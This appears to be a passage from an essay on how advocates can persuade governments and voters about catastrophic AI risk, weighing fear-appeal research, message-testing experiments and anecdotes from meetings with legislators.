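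The American security survey also suggests that conversation isn't enough. Nearly all its respondents had worked on AI, and many were worried, yet the government's main measures for AI developers remained voluntary. These specialists more often advise the most powerful people than rank among them, so Segerie could still be right about presidents and ministers.

He divides policymakers into those who know about concerns over catastrophic AI risk, those who share them, those who push for safety, and those who make personal sacrifices to do so. He estimates that about 40 members of Congress had given attention to the risk and that about three belonged in the last group.

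One reader thought this was to be expected, because laws about hypothetical dangers usually miss the real problem and effective regulation comes only after something goes wrong. Segerie doubts that a disaster would be enough. He cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who thinks that a warning event changes someone's mind only if three things are true:

1. The person already believes that such an event would be evidence of danger.
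2. They can quickly recognise that it has happened.
3. It points to an obvious next step.

Mythos met these conditions for hacking but not for loss of control. Segerie found that it made people in ministerial offices more interested in cybersecurity, but their interest went no further, and some asked him whether it was all hype. He wrote this before the public knew about that summer's break-ins. Australia's response to the Medicare breach is partial evidence against his pessimism, although ministers there had begun to change course before they learned of the breach.

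Segerie also assumes that convinced leaders would have effective measures to adopt. He relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if little changed and 7 percent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19 percent, which means an agreement would reduce the risk by 58 percent rather than 84 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but how much leaders are willing to give up for an agreement should depend on how much it would reduce the risk. Another reader doubted that today's best practices would be sufficient. Segerie replied that governments would find out only by enforcing them, since measures such as incident reporting also produce evidence about whether the others work.

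### Fear without a remedy

An advocate meeting a minister has to decide how frightening to be. The extended parallel process model, proposed by the communication researcher Kim Witte in 1992, describes how people respond to such warnings. According to the model, people ignore a warning unless they think the danger is serious and likely to affect them. If they feel threatened, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

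Suppose an adviser persuades a minister that AI could kill everyone, but the only remedy the adviser can offer is a treaty the minister thinks China will never sign. According to Witte's model, the minister may stop thinking about the problem or conclude that the adviser was exaggerating. De Swaan would expect the minister to be concerned but resigned. If Witte is right, a researcher who surveyed the minister a month later might record that the minister had never been worried. Some leaders could therefore disbelieve the warnings because they have no remedy they trust.

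The security specialists do not show this pattern. Many rated the risk as high and had little confidence in institutions, yet still favoured action. But people who cope with a danger by avoiding the subject are unlikely to volunteer for a long survey about it.

Experiments support part of Witte's model. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with control conditions. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61 percent of the control group.

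Frightening messages worked better when they also told people they could protect themselves, which supports de Swaan's view that threat and efficacy belief work together. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without such a statement still had some effect, and they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Their results give little support to the idea that fear without a remedy makes people do less.

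Much of this research concerned health, where a person can often act alone by taking a test or giving up cigarettes. That isn't true of loss of control over AI, so advocates who apply these results to AI have to assume that telling people to support a law works like telling them to see a doctor.

### Extinction compared with nearer harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

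In a simplified version of the scoring, if a message appears 100 times and people choose it as the strongest 40 times and the weakest 15 times, it scores 40 − 15 = 25. Reversing those counts gives −25, and equal counts give zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, it was the weakest or second weakest theme for most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that it was the weakest in every group.

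The scores show only how the messages compare with one another. If all 18 became twice as persuasive, the scores would stay the same, so even the lowest-scoring message might persuade many people. The researchers also asked which message would make people act, but did not observe whether anyone acted.

The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that they apply to AI. Respondents may have thought extinction unlikely, or believed in the danger but doubted that a petition would prevent it. The last possibility would fit Witte's model, and researchers could test it by adding a credible remedy to half of the extinction messages.

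A professional policy advocate who replied to Segerie's post described a larger experiment by Social Change Lab, with about 3,500 people and eleven kinds of harm. Extinction again did worst. But people who read about wars fought with AI became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself, perhaps because they could see how a catastrophe might happen. Anger predicted willingness to act, but anxiety and fear did not.

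According to the same account, the experiment contradicts Trippenbach and colleagues on jobs. People raised job loss first without prompting, but it was among the least effective harms at getting them to act. But Trippenbach and colleagues report something similar from their focus groups, where people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. They felt threatened, but the remedy they had in mind was private, like the guards and bulletproof cars of wealthy Brazilians. A message can make people care about a danger without making them think the government should deal with it.

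### What tests on the public cannot show about officials

These results could affect governments most directly through voters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about harms such as suicides linked to chatbots will lead politicians to require safety tests, independent audits and liability for developers, which could also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. If the plan worked, legislators would be acting partly from fear of losing office, and they could reduce the risk of losing control of AI without believing that the risk is real.

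The tests are much weaker evidence about how officials would respond to a warning. A citizen who reads about extinction can do little except sign a petition, while a minister can propose a law or fund an inspectorate. According to Witte's model, the same message could therefore lead the citizen to avoid the subject and the minister to act. But the minister may also know more about the obstacles. Officials have staff who can question a claim, and they hear from lobbyists who dispute it. Acting may also hurt them politically, while choosing a message in an online survey carries no such risk.

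Researchers also cannot assume that officials rank dangers as the public does. The American security specialists ranked misuse by adversaries first, whereas warnings about weapons of mass destruction had only moderate success with the public. Officials responsible for deterring enemies may find such warnings more relevant than warnings about jobs.

The evidence from people who have talked to officials is anecdotal. One American who replied to Segerie had never persuaded a political professional with an argument about superintelligence, but had succeeded with one about terrorists using AI to make a virus. In Canada, according to Segerie, a single campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a public statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. The two accounts seem to differ on whether warnings about superintelligence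 persuade politicians, and people are more likely to report successful meetings than failed ones.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislative offices about AI policy and randomly varied the emails' content. The offices engaged with stories about as much as with expert information. Measures of engagement such as clicks on links show whether an office paid attention, but not whether it made AI policy a priority. The experiment also did not test whether frightening messages are more effective than reassuring ones.

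A similar experiment could test the claim about threats more directly. Researchers would send some legislators' offices a warning about a danger to the public, and others a warning about a danger that could also reach legislators themselves. Half of each group would also read about a workable remedy. Researchers could then track which legislators sponsored a bill or gave staff time to the problem. If the claim is right, the legislators who read about both a remedy and a danger to themselves should do the most.
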